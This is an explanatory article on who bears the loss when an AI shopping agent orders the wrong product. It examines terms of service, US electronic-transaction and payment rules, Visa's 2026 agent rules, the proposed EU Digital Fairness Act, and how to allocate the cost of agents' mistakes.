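The shopper could also argue that the company behind the agent should pay, because its product ignored a clear instruction. The first obstacle is usually the terms of service. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for US users, for example, offered its services "as is", sent most disputes to arbitration, and capped its liability at $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. For a user who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240. Those terms predate Dots, so they may not reflect what a Dots user could claim today, but they are evidence of the industry's usual approach.

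Goodwin's lawyers consider disputes between a user and the agent's maker the unsettled part of the law. Courts would have to decide them case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent processed the request and what records exist. In their example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition.

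The monitor is an easier case on that point, since the shopper explicitly asked for the highest resolution. A shopper whose only complaint was that the screen was too wide for the desk would have a weaker claim. But even the first shopper has to prove that the 5K monitor was on sale that day, which a signed mandate wouldn't show. If the store takes the monitor back, the shopper may lose only $30, and hardly anyone would go to arbitration over that.

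From December 9, 2026, new EU rules treat software as a product and can make its maker liable for a defect without proof of fault. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money a shopper loses when an agent orders the wrong monitor.

### Whether the shopper authorized the purchase

If the shopper didn't authorize the purchase, the store may have no contract to enforce, and the bank may have to refund the payment. These are separate legal questions and could have different answers.

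Whether an agent's order binds the shopper depends mainly on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without reviewing each one. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or read the terms. The drafters' comments describe the program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A shopper who tells an agent to buy a monitor is therefore probably bound by the order, even if the agent orders the wrong one.

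The act lets people undo some mistaken transactions, but this exception fits shopping agents' errors poorly. It applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with the other side's program, and that program offers no chance to prevent or correct it. When a shopping agent places a wrong order, the error was made by the shopper's own program, and most stores display the order for review before payment. The individual must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the goods.

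The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, upholds contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. In an extreme case, such as an agent ordering 20 monitors when the shopper asked for one, a court might therefore decide that the shopper isn't responsible for the other 19, especially if the store had reason to suspect a mistake.

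Regulation E is the main US rule for payments from a bank account, including debit card payments. Goodwin's lawyers read it as presuming that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave an agent the means to pay, even if the agent then did something the consumer didn't intend. Chargeflow explains that, under the official interpretation, someone who lends a card to a relative or co-worker is liable if the borrower overspends, until they tell the bank that the borrower may no longer use the card.

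Goodwin's lawyers think this largely settles the matter for AI, whether the third party is a person or software. But Chargeflow, which sells merchants tools for fighting disputes, considers the question open and cites a law firm and a bank trade group that have both raised it. Regulation E doesn't mention AI agents, and Chargeflow found no guidance on them from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the rule.

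The gap may matter less than it seems, because the payment for the 4K monitor was authorized whether a court treats the agent as a tool or its maker as someone who borrowed the card. The shopper made the payment in the first case and is liable for what the borrower did in the second.

The shopper has a better argument that an order was unauthorized when the agent never had general access to the money. With ChatGPT Wallet, for example, each approval covers one order, so if a different order went through, the user could reasonably say that nobody had authority to make it. A shopper who had already told the bank to cut the agent off would also have a strong case.

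Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which has a broader test. A payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Authority is apparent when it reasonably looked as though the cardholder had allowed the payment. According to Goodwin, a payment by an agent that went beyond its instructions arguably counts as authorized under this test.

How much the shopper can lose depends heavily on whether the payment was authorized. For an unauthorized credit card payment, the shopper loses at most $50 and would get back at least $279 of the monitor's $329 price. For an unauthorized debit card payment, Chargeflow puts the limit at $50 if the shopper reports the problem within two business days and up to $500 after that, which is more than the monitor cost. These limits don't apply to authorized payments.

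### What regulators and card networks did in 2026

The clearest new rule, in Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, makes the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by a company that makes payments through an agent. Chargeflow reports that the rules also require the agent to use only criteria set by the cardholder, and require the provider to keep each order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules don't create a separate dispute process for agent purchases.

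According to Goodwin, following the networks' rules doesn't protect an agent's maker from lawsuits by its own customers. A shopper whose agent ignored the instruction "highest resolution" could sue the maker for exceeding its authority, and the stored confirmation might serve as evidence.

Banks are also limiting their exposure. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). This precaution is sensible as long as wallets that issue a token for each purchase still work.

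US regulators have mostly held back from regulating AI agents. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on them. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. The UK Treasury has asked whether its payment rules on consent and liability need to change, but had not published its response by mid-November.

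The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11. Users would choose whether an agent asks them before every purchase, before some purchases or not at all. They would keep their consumer rights, including the 14-day right of withdrawal, even if they chose not to be asked. If an agent's provider is paid to propose a purchase or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, it would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation regardless of the setting. The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, and national law would still determine whether a contract is valid.

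### Where the loss should fall

There is a fair case for leaving the loss with the shopper, who chose to use an agent, saves time by using one, and is the only one who knows about the narrow desk or the laptop without an HDMI port. If someone else always paid, shoppers would have less reason to write a clear request or read the approval screen, and some would blame the agent whenever they changed their minds. But while reading the approval screen carefully would have caught the problem with Smith's eggs, it wouldn't have revealed the 5K monitor.

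The maker is in a better position to prevent that kind of mistake because it designs the search and the permission prompts, and it can see the same error across thousands of orders. It can also spread the cost. If 5% of orders were wrong and each cost $30 to put right, covering them all would cost $1.50 per order, or less than 1% of a $200 purchase. But many requests have no clear right answer, and a maker that had to pay for every disappointing purchase might raise its prices or make the agent ask for approval so often that delegating would save little time. Free agents that people run on their own computers may also have no company behind them to pay.

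When a store ticks a warranty in advance or hides a fee, it should bear the resulting loss, because it wrote the page that the agent read. Stores also handle returns already, but an honest store that sent what was ordered has done nothing wrong and may not know that an agent placed the order. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's maker by contract, but Goodwin's lawyers doubt that smaller ones have the bargaining power. If stores had to pay for agents' errors, more of them would probably block agents.

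It seems fairest to charge whoever could most easily have prevented the mistake. Meta could have written a clearer prompt for Robb, and Smith could have checked his cart. But establishing the cause takes records that the maker usually holds, and an investigation can easily cost more than the $30 in dispute. For ordinary goods, free returns paid for by the maker or the wallet provider would be cheaper than deciding who was at fault. A non-refundable flight is different because the loss may be large enough to justify examining the records.
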